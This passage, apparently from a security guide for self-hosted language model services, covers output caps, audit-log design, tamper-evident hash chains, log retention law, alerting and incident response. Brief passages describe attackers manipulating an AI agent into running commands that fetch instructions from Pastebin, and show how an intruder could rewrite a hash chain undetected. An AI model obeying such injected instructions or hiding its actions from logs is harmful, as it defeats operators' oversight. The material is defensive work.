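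| Fair scheduling with fixed turns | The answer pauses repeatedly when the server is busy |
| Blocking after several long outputs | The user loses access for a time, as may colleagues who share the address |
| Loop detection | Useful but repetitive output, such as a long table, may stop early |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | A user with hard problems may receive a ban |
| Prompt screening | All requests start later, and the filter may refuse a complex task |
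| More GPUs | None, but the operator pays more |

If each turn is 1,024 tokens, an answer of 8,000 tokens goes back to the queue seven times. Li and colleagues report that such interruptions significantly slowed long tasks like mathematical problems. At each pause, the server must also store the cached text or compute it again later.

An output cap's effect on legitimate users is the easiest to estimate, because the operator can look up how long legitimate answers usually are. If a service gives 20,000 answers a day and 99.5% of them end within 4,000 tokens, a cap of 4,000 cuts off 100 answers a day. The application should tell those users that the answer is incomplete and let them continue it in a new request. The server has to process the earlier text again, but this is much faster than generating it.

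The operator can also allow established accounts longer answers and limit how many of these run at once. On the GPU whose cache has room for 176,000 tokens, ten requests of up to 16,000 tokens each, including the prompt, could take up 160,000 and leave only 16,000 for other users. A limit of five would keep the total to at most 80,000, even if an attacker has stolen an established account. When all five places are taken, a legitimate user with a long task waits instead of being refused.

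### Attacks on real providers

Known attacks on large providers look different from these experiments. In late January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its services. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS reported reflection attacks on DeepSeek's API. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to many public servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim.

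Such a flood fills the network connection without sending the model a prompt. Output caps, memory quotas and prompt filters have no effect on it, because they apply only to requests that reach the gateway. The operator needs a network provider or a specialised filtering service to remove the traffic before it reaches the company's connection. In contrast, the attacker in the *Chatter Attack* test sent two short requests a minute, which no filter for network floods would detect.

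DeepSeek's response, pausing registrations, is still useful against attacks that depend on new accounts. It blocks new fake accounts while existing users continue to work, but it also turns away genuine new users and does nothing about accounts the attacker opened earlier.

Two cases from 2026 show how much model traffic attackers can generate, even when they are not trying to cause an outage. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic used 1,200 times as many accounts as the attacker in the *Chatter Attack* test, so defences that work only against a single account or address would not have stopped them. In the theft that Wiz investigated, attackers made an average of 444 calls a minute with one stolen key alone.

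None of these cases is a documented attack that used specially prepared prompts to exhaust a provider's GPUs. Such attacks may have gone unreported, since from outside they look like ordinary overload and providers rarely publish the details of an outage. A large provider can also spread a few hundred long answers over many machines. A company with one or two GPU servers cannot, so the laboratory results are more relevant to it than the incidents at large providers.

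## Deciding what to log and protecting the record

An attack that uses up the GPU's capacity can look like ordinary heavy traffic. To tell them apart, the operator needs to log who sent each request and how much computation it required. The operator has to choose these fields beforehand, because missing data can't be added to old logs.

### Metrics, debugging logs and audit logs

Performance metrics are totals and averages over many requests, such as the average time to first token or the share of the KV cache in use. They can show that the service slowed down at 14:10, but not whose requests caused it. Debugging logs contain whatever developers need to find a fault. Developers change the format freely, and machines often discard old entries when the disk fills.

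Investigators use audit logs to reconstruct an attack and find its cause (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*). An audit log therefore needs stable fields, an entry for every relevant event, and protection from the people and programs whose actions it records. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out that the usual tools for tracing AI agents keep logs that the operator can change. Such logs are fine for debugging, but not for a dispute in which the operator may want to alter them.

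The audit log should have its own store. If it shares one with the debugging logs, every developer who investigates a fault also has access to the audit records.

### The fields of an audit record

This sample is the gateway's final entry for one request to the nine-machine chat service.

| Field | Sample value | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 3 December 2026, 09:14:07.41 to 09:14:16.20 UTC | Puts events in order |
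| Trace identifier | 7f3a91c2 | Links all entries about this request |
| Caller | User 4127 | Identifies the account |
| Key identifier | vk-support-03 | Shows which key to revoke |
| Source address | 10.8.0.23 | Helps distinguish the user from a thief |
| Model and version | Qwen3-8B, weights 9c41e0, vLLM 0.30.0 | Shows whether a known flaw could be involved |
| Tokens | 5,000 input, 410 output | Shows load and cost |
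| Limits applied | 44,000-token quota, request allowed | Shows whether the limits worked |
| Tool calls | One (customer_lookup) | Points to actions outside the model |
| Data accessed | Documents D-881 and D-902, one customer row | Shows what may have leaked |
| Settings version | 118 | Points to the last administrative change |
| Text | Hash and a reference to an encrypted copy | Gives access to the content, if it still exists |

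The gateway should also write a short entry when the request arrives. Otherwise a request that crashes the server, such as the one-pixel image that stops some vLLM servers, might leave no entry. Refused requests need entries too. The log must identify the key only by its identifier and must never contain the key itself.

The gateway can log only the reverse proxy's address as the source unless the proxy passes on the user's. The proxy should overwrite any address header the caller supplies, since a caller can forge one.

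Meta's *Security in production*, a guide to running Llama models, includes a sample record with the same weakness. The record lists the web application's account and an internal address as the caller, so an investigator could tell that the application had used the model, but not for whom. It also lacks token counts and a trace identifier.

Each administrative change needs a log entry with the old value, the new value and the person responsible. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording approvals and exceptions in the same log as technical events. In their hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank has to find out which model version and prompt template were live at the time and who approved them. Without such a log, the answers are scattered across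 configuration files and emails. The researchers wrote a small open-source library to show that the approach is practical, but did not test whether it speeds up investigations.

For agents, Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, along with any policy check and human approval between them. They leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

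They also tested how much separate fields help searches. In a synthetic log with a planted attack, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 entries, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. The researchers designed both the log and the questions, and they used plain logging as the comparison. An established log-search product would probably have done better than the text search.

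### One request across five components

The sample request produced seven entries, all with the trace identifier 7f3a91c2.

| Seconds after 09:14 | Component | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 7.41 | Gateway | Accepts a request from user 4127 |
| 7.46 | Retrieval database | Returns documents D-881 and D-902 |
| 7.53 | Inference server | Reads 2,300 tokens and generates 60, including a tool request |
| 8.90 | Tool runner | Checks permission and looks up customer 5521 |
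| 8.93 | Customer database | Returns one row to the account tool_reader |
| 9.00 | Inference server | Reads 2,700 tokens and generates 350 |
| 16.20 | Gateway | Finishes the answer and writes the totals |

Without the trace identifier, the customer database's entry would show only that tool_reader had requested a row. The tool runner uses that account for everyone, so the entry wouldn't identify user 4127. Matching entries by time doesn't work on a busy service because requests overlap. If 20,000 requests arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and each takes 8.8 seconds, about six are running at any moment.

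The gateway should create a random identifier for each request and ignore any that the caller sends, because a caller could reuse someone else's to confuse an investigation. It passes the identifier along in a header, and each component copies it into its own log entries. Databases often have no field for it, but the tool runner can add it to the query as a comment.

### Whether to keep prompts and answers

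Official and industry advice conflict on what to log. The NSA and its partners want logs to cover inputs and outputs, while Meta tells operators never to log raw prompts or responses and to keep metadata and hashes instead. An operator can also keep the text of a random sample of prompts and responses.

At 20,000 requests a day like the sample, 183 days of logs would take up 13 GB for metadata and 45 GB for text. Each request produces about 3.6 kB of metadata, in seven entries of 512 bytes, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their full system. The text of each request comes to 3,050 tokens, or about 12.2 kB at four bytes per token, if the operator stores each part only once.

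| | Metadata and all text | Metadata and hashes | Metadata and 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative value | Shows what the caller asked and received | Shows who did what and when, and can confirm a known text | Shows typical use but usually misses a particular request |
| Privacy | Copies everything users paste in | Reveals habits, and sometimes short prompts | Copies a few users' texts in full |
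| Storage for six months | 58 GB | 13 GB | 13.6 GB |
| Legal exposure | A court can order the operator to hand over all of it | Little text to hand over | Some text to hand over |

Storage is a minor concern at this scale, since 58 GB costs about a dollar a month at two cents per gigabyte. A service with a million requests a day would need 2.9 TB. Agents can produce far more data. In the earlier example of a task with 100 tool calls, the repeated histories totaled 5.25 million tokens, about 21 MB. The final history was only 102,000 tokens, or 0.4 MB, so the operator should store the new text from each step rather than the whole prompt.

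Investigators of a breach most urgently need to know what data the intruder reached, and they can often find out from metadata, because the databases log which documents and rows they return. They need the text to learn why something happened, for example whether an instruction hidden in a document caused a tool call.

A hash lets an investigator check whether a caller sent a particular prompt, but only if the investigator already has the exact text, down to the last space. The hash can also reveal a short prompt, although Meta's sample record describes it as a way to audit prompts without leaking data. If a prompt asks for the salary of an employee identified by a five-digit number, anyone who guesses the wording can compute all 100,000 possible hashes in about a second and find the match. The operator should therefore use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and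 keep that key outside the log store.

Random samples are useful for checking quality but weak as evidence. The thief in Wiz's Bedrock case at first made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each stolen key. A 1% sample would have had a 13% chance of including at least one of a key's calls on a day with 14 calls, and a 70% chance on a day with 120. If the operator does sample, it should select whole conversations rather than individual messages.

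A small service can reasonably keep metadata for at least six months and encrypted text for two weeks, and keep requests under investigation for longer. Two weeks is a compromise, because some attacks are discovered much later. CISA listed the GPUStack flaw 101 days after its disclosure. By then the text would have been deleted, but the metadata could still show which accounts had made requests.

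### When the log store leaks

In January 2025, Wiz found an open database belonging to DeepSeek that contained more than a million lines of logs.

InfoQ (2025) reports that DeepSeek's exposed database held chat histories, API secrets and operational details, and required no login. According to Fortune (2025), Wiz's researchers found it within minutes of starting to look. DeepSeek secured it quickly. Wiz's account establishes what data was exposed, but not whether anyone else had copied it.

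The database also gave visitors full control, so an intruder could have read, changed or deleted the logs. A login and a firewall rule would have prevented this. Even without those controls, keeping secrets out of the logs would have limited the damage, because an intruder who read the chats would not also have obtained working keys.

Secrets can also enter a log by accident, as keys did in the LiteLLM fault of March 2026. The safest approach is to have the gateway write only fields on an approved list, because a filter that removes known secrets from complete requests will miss any secret in an unexpected format.

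Few people need to read the log. Meta recommends a separate auditor role that can read the logs and security settings but change nothing. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging each export of evidence, so the operator knows who has seen it.

### Making changes to the log visible

An intruder who takes over the gateway will want to remove the entries about the break-in. The simplest protection is for the gateway to send each entry to the log server immediately, using credentials that can add entries but not read, change or delete them. The log server then copies the entries to storage in a separate cloud account, which requires adding one outgoing connection to the list of allowed flows. Many cloud providers offer a retention lock for this storage, which stops even administrators from deleting a file before a set date.

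A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each entry's chain value depends on its content and on the previous value:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256 for H. The example below uses arithmetic simple enough to check by hand, although it would be useless against a real attacker. Each entry contains only a token count. The chain starts at 1, and each new value is the remainder when 31 times the previous value, plus the token count, is divided by 997.

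| Entry | Tokens | Chain value | Tokens after tampering | Recalculated chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 441 | 410 | 441 |
| 2 | 800 | 513 | 80 | 790 |
| 3 | 120 | 71 | 120 | 682 |

Suppose an intruder changes the second entry from 800 tokens to 80. Anyone who recalculates the chain will get 790 where the log has 513, which reveals the change. If the intruder replaces 513 with 790, the third entry no longer matches. But if the intruder also replaces 71 with 682, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept the original 71 can detect the change.

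Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If the intruder removes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* describes a screening system for AI-designed DNA that detects such deletions by checking the log against a final chain value and an entry count, both stored elsewhere.

A shortened chain looks the same as a log that was always shorter, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. Replaying the chain therefore can't confirm that nobody has shortened the log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does.

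The log server should therefore regularly sign a checkpoint containing the time, the number of entries and the latest chain value, and send it to the separate account. In the example, the checkpoint would contain the count 3 and the value 71. The interval between checkpoints determines how much recent history an attacker could remove without immediate detection, as *AuthGuard-R* (2026) explains for a robot control system. The sample service writes about 290 entries a minute in working hours, so a checkpoint every minute leaves at most about 290 entries unprotected. For high-risk systems, *AuthGuard-R* suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action.

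The signing key must be out of an intruder's reach, or the intruder can sign a false history. An older method changes the key after each entry and destroys the previous one, so that someone who breaks in later cannot forge earlier entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that this method requires careful key management and that a verifier has to check the entries one after another.

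Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their system by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A plain chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing those at the last entry. Combining every 100 entries under a joint hash caught all the edits and deletions. These rates apply to an attacker who, unlike the intruder in the example, does not recalculate the later values. The last entry also completed a group of 100, so the test did not cover entries still waiting for their group to fill.

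The protection adds very little time, about 27 microseconds per entry, and about 240 bytes. The reported figures of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry are totals for the full system, and they include the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging took.

Their system also publishes the joint hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network, so outsiders can check the log without trusting the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider publishing the hashes worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party beforehand. They think a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for a company's internal audits.

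All machines should set their clocks from the same source and record times in UTC. If the tool runner's clock were three seconds slow, the customer lookup in the sample would appear to happen 1.5 seconds before the user's request. The log server should add to every entry the time it received it, which reveals wrong clocks and limits how far an intruder can backdate an entry.

### Events that never reach the log

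None of these measures can prove that the log is complete or true. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry to protect. An intruder who controls a machine can also send false entries, which the chain will preserve. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even accurate entries show only the order of events, not that one caused another.

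Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, had a gap of this kind in 2025. The audit log normally named any file Copilot summarised, but the name was missing if the user asked Copilot not to include a link to the file. Zack Korman describes finding the gap on 4 July, while testing a product that relied on the log, in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) clarifies that Copilot still produced an audit event, just without the file name, and heise online's *AI assistant* likewise describes an empty log entry. An investigator who searched the log for everyone who had opened the file would have found no record of Copilot's access.

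Microsoft told Korman that it would complete the fix on 17 August. It assigned no CVE and said it had no plans to inform customers, although the logging gap could occur by chance and Zenity's technology chief had reported it a year earlier. Customers therefore had no reason to suspect that their older logs were incomplete. Korman's account gives only one side of the dispute with Microsoft, but the other two reports describe the same fault.

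Datadog Security Labs found a similar problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Some administrative changes did not produce the log events listed in Microsoft's documentation.

Operators should therefore test the log instead of relying on documentation. They can open a marked file through the assistant in several ways, change a harmless setting, and check that every action appears with all its fields. Logging events where they happen also helps. In the sample request, the customer database writes its own entry, so the log includes the lookup whether or not the model mentions it in the answer. Comparing independent counts can reveal other gaps. If a provider bills for 12.4 million output tokens and the gateway has logged 11.9 million, the operator needs to find out what caused the difference.

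The operator also has to decide what happens when the log server is unavailable. The gateway can store entries temporarily, but if it runs out of space, it has to either refuse requests or continue without logging them. A sensible compromise is to refuse administrative changes and tool calls that alter data, but still answer ordinary questions.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but usually not a general office assistant.

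*Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It does not specify whether a language model's log must contain prompts and answers. For a system that screens applicants, metadata alone would hardly reveal unfair treatment, so the operator would probably need to log some of the text.

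Under the Act, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Providers develop a system, or have one developed, and offer or use it under their own name. Deployers, who use a system under their own authority, must also keep logs for at least six months under the European Commission's *Article 26*. A company that builds its own screening tool on an open model can be both a provider and a deployer. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

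None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, moved the dates:

| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

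The amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to order some operators to keep any data it considers necessary to check compliance. This power applies mainly to companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as well as to very large online platforms. It would not normally cover a small company that runs someone else's open model.

### Deletion duties and court orders

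EU data-protection law, by contrast, lets an operator keep personal data only as long as necessary for its purpose, and people can often demand its deletion. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law requires otherwise.

Deleting text is difficult in a log that nobody can change. One solution is to store the text encrypted outside the chain and put only its keyed hash in the chain. The operator can then delete the text by destroying its encryption key, and the chain stays valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each entry's key from a group key, so anyone with the group key can recreate an entry's key after it is destroyed. Using a separate random key for each user and month avoids this. The metadata still contains personal data, such as the user number, so destroying the text key may not fully satisfy the law.

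Courts can also stop an operator from deleting chats. In May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. He accepted that some users might want to delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright.

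OpenAI's duty to preserve new outputs ended on 26 September 2025, according to TechRound. Under the exceptions quoted by Willison (2025), the logs already saved remained accessible and OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged.

Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search for relevant conversations instead, but the court refused. Wang reasoned that removing identifying details and restricting access to the data protected users enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026.

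Two months later, Wang ordered the release of 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predated OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected text. An operator in a similar case would need a reliable record of when such a filter took effect.

Deleting logs also carries legal risks. In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They say the company deleted conversation logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). These are allegations, not court findings. Keeping chats has also led to a lawsuit, in which two users accuse OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions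 Of Private Chats*).

A short retention period means less text exists when a dispute begins, but a court can still order the operator to keep new text. The log store therefore needs a way to suspend deletion for particular accounts and dates, or the operator may have to suspend it for everyone. Each routine deletion should leave an audit entry with the time, the rule applied and the number of records removed, so the operator can later show that it followed a fixed schedule.

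## Using logs to detect an attack and respond to it

An audit log limits the damage from an attack only if someone acts on it. In June 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately left a working Amazon access key in a public file on GitHub. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes. Amazon noticed the exposed key the same day and sent a warning. A company that had leaked the key by accident could have revoked it then, but Permiso left it active to watch the attackers. Forty-one days later, one of them began using it heavily, and Permiso counted more than 75,000 successful model calls over two days. Amazon blocked the calls about 35 hours after the heavy use began.

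If an attack continues until someone stops it, the loss is roughly

loss = loss per hour × (hours to detect + hours to respond)

A stolen Bedrock key costs an estimated $2,400 an hour, as noted earlier, so a team that takes an hour to notice and another half hour to revoke the key would lose $3,600.

### Alerts for a language model service

| Alert | Where the evidence is | Common harmless cause |
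|---|---|---|
| A key's hourly spending is several times its usual level | Gateway log, provider's usage data | A product launch or batch job |
| Someone uses a server's key from an unlisted address | Gateway log, provider's log | The company has moved the server |
| A key requests a model that nobody in the company uses | Gateway log, provider's log | A developer is trying a new model |
| An inference server contacts an unlisted internal address | Firewall log, host's network log | A wrong setting |
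| A gateway or inference server starts a shell (a program that runs typed commands) | Host's process log | An administrator is at work |
| Someone turns off or redirects logging | Cloud provider's activity log | A planned change |
| A machine stops sending log entries | Log server | A network fault |

Spending alerts catch heavy use but miss the low-volume testing that often comes first. The thief in Wiz's Bedrock case began with 14 to 120 calls a day, which would cost $1.40 to $12 a day at ten cents a call. An alert for each new combination of key, IP address and model could have fired on the first call.

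*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who used a different IP address for every request to a company's AWS account in November 2025. A rule that counts suspicious requests per address would miss this, but a list of permitted addresses would still work because every request from outside the list raises an alert. Such lists work well for keys used by servers, but not for keys used by staff who travel.

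The same intruder called nine models from five developers. Brucato and Clark treat the use of a model that nobody in the account normally uses as a warning sign, and recommend a policy that blocks every model not on an allowlist. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* fires when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. A thief can avoid triggering it by calling a model without requesting the list, as Permiso saw attackers do to test whether a key worked.

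The operator should list the connections that inference servers are expected to make and raise an alert for any other. Sysdig recommends an alert whenever an inference server contacts a private, local or metadata address, reasoning that this should never happen in normal operation, but that rule is too strict for many installations. In the nine-machine service, the inference servers have to contact the log server, and a server with a cloud role needs the metadata service.

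### Intruders who check whether logging is on

In the November intrusion, the attacker read the setting that controls whether Amazon's model service logs prompts and answers. Logging was off, and the attacker then started calling models. Amazon's separate activity log still recorded the calls, but not the prompts or answers.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* sends an alert when anyone deletes or overwrites this setting. By overwriting it, an intruder can redirect the log to a place the company doesn't monitor while logging still appears to be on. The rule runs every five minutes. It would not have fired in the November case, because the intruder only read the setting. A second alert could cover reads by any identity that has never read the setting before.

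Some software for sharing stolen keys makes the same check. The most popular such program that Permiso found will not, by default, use a key if prompt logging is on. None of Permiso's affected clients had turned it on. This suggests that logging deters some thieves, but the evidence is weak because prompt logging on Bedrock is off by default. Permiso's decoy had logging on and still received the 75,000 calls.

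### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,099 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alerts, or 9%, are real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 92 hours a day, the work of 11 or 12 people. Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change these figures. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to 0.01%.

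A second signal can achieve more than that. Suppose 90% of malicious requests, but only 1% of legitimate ones, use a key from an unfamiliar address. If the two signals are independent, alerting only when both are present leaves 89 real alerts and ten false ones. That makes 90% of alerts real, but the team misses ten more malicious requests.

Signals are often correlated. For example, a developer who starts a large job from a new server may trigger both. If a tenth of the first detector's false alarms also come from unfamiliar addresses, 100 false alarms remain and only 47% of the alerts are real. The operator should measure how often the two signals coincide in ordinary traffic before relying on the combination.

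Grouping alerts by key also helps, because the team needs to find the stolen key rather than every request made with it. Suppose the million requests come from 2,000 keys, or 500 each. An ordinary key then gets one false flag every two days on average. If all 100 malicious requests come from one key, that key gets about 99 flags in a day. An alert set at ten flags per key per day would identify it with almost no false alarms. But a program that sends the same unusual prompt all day could also reach ten, so the operator may need to exempt it.

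Alerts about machines are easier to handle because there are far fewer of them. If administrators open a shell on the gateway three times a week and an intruder does so once a year, fewer than 1% of those alerts come from an intruder. The team can still check every alert by asking whether an administrator opened the shell.

Microsoft recommends combining signals to detect an attack. When it investigated a compromised LiteLLM gateway, the earliest useful sign was that the gateway had started shells and other programs it doesn't need to forward requests. One such event may be maintenance, so Microsoft has more confidence in an alert if the new program also searches for secrets and contacts an outside address. Starting a shell is a less useful sign on the workflow tool Kestra, which runs scripts as part of normal use.

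Waiting for several signals can delay detection. In another of Microsoft's cases, an attack on the document-search program RAGFlow, the server contacted an outside callback address several days before the intruder ran code on it. A rule that required both events would have fired days after the first one. It makes sense to check a single early sign during working hours and wake someone only when several signs appear together.

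### What Wiz's honeypots recorded

In a 2026 study, Wiz examined 90 days of data from decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB, Ollama and other AI services. Several of the attacks on these decoys would have left little trace in a request log.

One attack used LiteLLM's feature for testing a connection to a tool server. The attackers entered a fake server whose start command downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner. The command then returned a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted the downloaded files while the miner kept running. The request log might show only a successful test, and a disk scan would find almost nothing, but a process log would show that the gateway had started Python, which had started an unknown program.

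In other attacks, the commands appeared to come from an AI agent that the attackers had manipulated. The first command only looked up a name on the attackers' server, which confirmed that the agent could run commands. Later commands fetched harmful instructions from Pastebin, a public site for sharing text, so the instructions stayed out of the application's logs and the attackers could change them at any time. Process monitoring could still record what the machine ran.

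Attackers also looked for LiteLLM's master key in memory, since a key that exists only there won't turn up in a search of the disk. Wiz says they read it from the running gateway, but the command Wiz published starts a new Python program with its own memory, which would not normally contain the gateway's key. The command is therefore better evidence of an attempt than of a successful theft. Microsoft has firmer evidence from a real intrusion, in which the attacker used the operating system to read the gateway's environment variables, including provider keys and the database login.

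Wiz doesn't say how many decoys it ran or how many attacks it recorded, so the study shows which methods attackers use but not how common they are. Wiz did not capture the prompts behind the attacks on agents, and the example it published is a reconstruction. Some of the commands in those attacks may have arrived through an ordinary software flaw instead of a prompt. The decoys had no real users, so they can't show how many false alarms process monitoring would cause. Wiz sells such monitoring, and its claim that the monitoring catches intrusions however the attacker got in is too strong.

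In the RAGFlow case, the intruder changed the program's start-up files so that RAGFlow itself copied each new provider key and sent it out. Code like this runs inside the application and need not start another program, so the operator also needs alerts for changed program files and unlisted outgoing connections to catch it.

### How quickly organisations notice intruders

The available figures cover organisations in general, not language model services, and most come from companies that sell detection or response.

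*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The median dwell time, the period from break-in to detection, rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days for espionage. Mandiant (2026) links the increase to intruders who hide in network devices that usually lack monitoring. The affected organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024.

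Organisations that found the intruder themselves took a median of about nine days, compared with 25 when an outsider told them, according to a summary of the same data that ZeroHunt quotes. Better monitoring may not explain the whole 16-day difference, because spies who avoid internal monitoring are also harder to find in other ways. The data also leaves out intruders nobody has found, so the true dwell times are probably longer.

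Logs have to be kept long enough to cover these times. One type of malware in Mandiant's cases stayed undetected for nearly 400 days, so a company that kept logs for 90 days could not find out how the intruder got in. Six months of metadata, the minimum suggested earlier for a small service, would also have been too short. Six months of metadata takes up only 13 GB, so a small service can keep two years of it.

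Simulated attacks test logs and alerts more directly. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports on 338 million attacks that the company Picus simulated in its customers' networks between January and June 2026. The networks logged 58% of the attacks but raised alerts for only 14%. If every attack that raised an alert was also logged, about three quarters of the logged attacks raised none.

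The 14% may make defences look worse than they are, since the networks blocked 69% of the attacks and a blocked attack doesn't always need an alert. Picus also sells attack simulation, and its customers are not a random sample, but its breakdown of the causes is still useful. Slow or overloaded systems caused 49% of detection rule failures, and log collection problems caused 41%. An operator can find both kinds of failure by sending a harmless test event through each rule every day and checking that the alert arrives.

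Staff also have to review the alerts. Vectra AI's *2026 State of Threat Detection* (2026), a vendor's survey of security staff, reports that more than half of alerts go unaddressed.

Slow detection is associated with higher costs. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers a study, conducted with the Ponemon Institute, of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. According to Underhill's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, and shorter ones $4.32 million. Faster detection would not necessarily save the $1.33 million difference, because large, complicated breaches take longer to resolve and cost more anyway.

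The average breach in that study lasted 247 days, which SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* divides into 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. Mandiant's figure of 14 days is much shorter partly because it is a median, which a few very long cases barely affect. The two studies also cover different incidents, so neither figure is a reliable target for an operator.

### The order of response

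The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts ordinary incident response to AI systems. Its steps include preserving evidence, throttling interfaces, revoking leaked keys and restoring service in phases. The table applies these steps to a stolen key and to a server that has run out of capacity.

| Step | Stolen key | Exhausted server |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Suspend log deletion for the key and export its recent calls | Save the list of running requests, cache use and queue length |
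| Throttle or cut off | Revoke the key | Stop the largest requests and lower the limits of the callers who sent them |
| Isolate | Disconnect the machine that leaked the key, if known | Disconnect the server only if there are signs of an intruder |
| Revoke other access | Replace every credential the thief could have reached or created | Suspend the accounts and keys behind the attack |
| Patch | Close the leak | Fix the flaw or the limit that let the attack through |
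| Restore | Issue new keys and watch their use | Raise the limits in stages |

### A stolen key

The operator can revoke a stolen key immediately, because the evidence of its use is in the gateway's and provider's logs. In a routine replacement, the operator issues the new key before revoking the old one. Revoking first stops the application from working until it has the new key, but at $2,400 an hour, each minute of delay in revoking the key costs $40.

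An investigator may want to watch the thief for a while. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends that organisations weigh this against recovering quickly. If the key gives access only to a model, the gateway can limit it to one request a minute. At ten cents a request, this costs at most $6 an hour and still reveals the thief's addresses. Leaving the key active would be reckless if it reached customer data or cloud settings. The intruder in the November case was running code with administrator rights eight minutes after using the stolen credentials.

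Revoking the first key would not have removed that intruder, who had created a new administrator account and new keys for existing users. A script found in the company's storage would have set up a public web address that issued model credentials to any visitor, but the company cut off access before the intruder installed it. Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack: five user accounts and 14 temporary sessions. On Amazon's cloud, a temporary session can stay valid after the operator deletes the key that started it, so the operator has to end the sessions too.

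Before issuing new keys, the operator should make sure the intruder can't read them. Aqua Security, the developer of the scanner Trivy, disclosed a break-in on 1 March 2026 and began replacing its credentials. It didn't replace them all at once, and later acknowledged that the attackers might have seen the new ones. Trend Micro reports that on 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to put malicious code into 76 of the 77 releases of a Trivy tool. The malicious LiteLLM versions followed five days later.

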